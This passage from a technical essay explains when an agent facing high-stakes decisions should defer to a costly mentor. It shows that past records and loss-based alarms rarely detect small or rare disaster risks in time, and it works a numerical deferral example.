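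How much past performance this takes depends on the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 0.10, a designer would need about 29 comparable models, none of them actionably wrong. For a threshold of 0.001, the designer would need about 3,000. High stakes therefore lower the threshold so far that almost nobody has enough experience to estimate q.

Katz recommends checking how the decision changes over a range of costs, and a designer can vary q in the same way. If all plausible values of q are on the same side of the threshold, the agent doesn't need a precise estimate. If the threshold falls inside the plausible range and the stakes are high, deferring is the safer choice.

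### Losses that arrive too late

An alarm based on observed losses takes longer to go off when the tolerance is small. Shekhar and Ramdas find that the expected delay grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the increase in average loss. At a similar overall error rate, detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points takes at least 10,000 times as many observations as detecting a rise of 10 points. An agent whose mistakes cost 5,000 each would finish its 20 decisions long before the alarm could go off.

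Rare disasters are even harder to handle. Podkopaev and Ramdas let some mistakes count more than others, so a designer could enter a disaster as a loss of 1,000,000. But a thousand original cases without a disaster are still consistent with a risk of more than 0.3%, and the alarm would go off only on evidence that the risk in service was higher than that. It would almost certainly never detect a true risk of one in ten thousand. Their method also works with a fixed limit, which the designer could set at the break-even risk, but even then the alarm could not go off before the first disaster.

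Katz's rule can call for deferral before any loss occurs, but only if someone supplies a q that does not depend on having seen a loss. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of disaster is one in ten thousand instead of one in a million. A thousand trials without a disaster lower that chance only to about 9.1%, because such a record is likely at either risk. At the higher risk, acting loses 90 per action on average, or 1,800 over 20 actions. If a mentor costs 100 and can tell which risk is the real one, the agent should defer whenever q is above 5.6%. Both 10% and 9.1% are above that threshold, so the agent should call the mentor before the first trial and should still do so after a thousand trials without a disaster.
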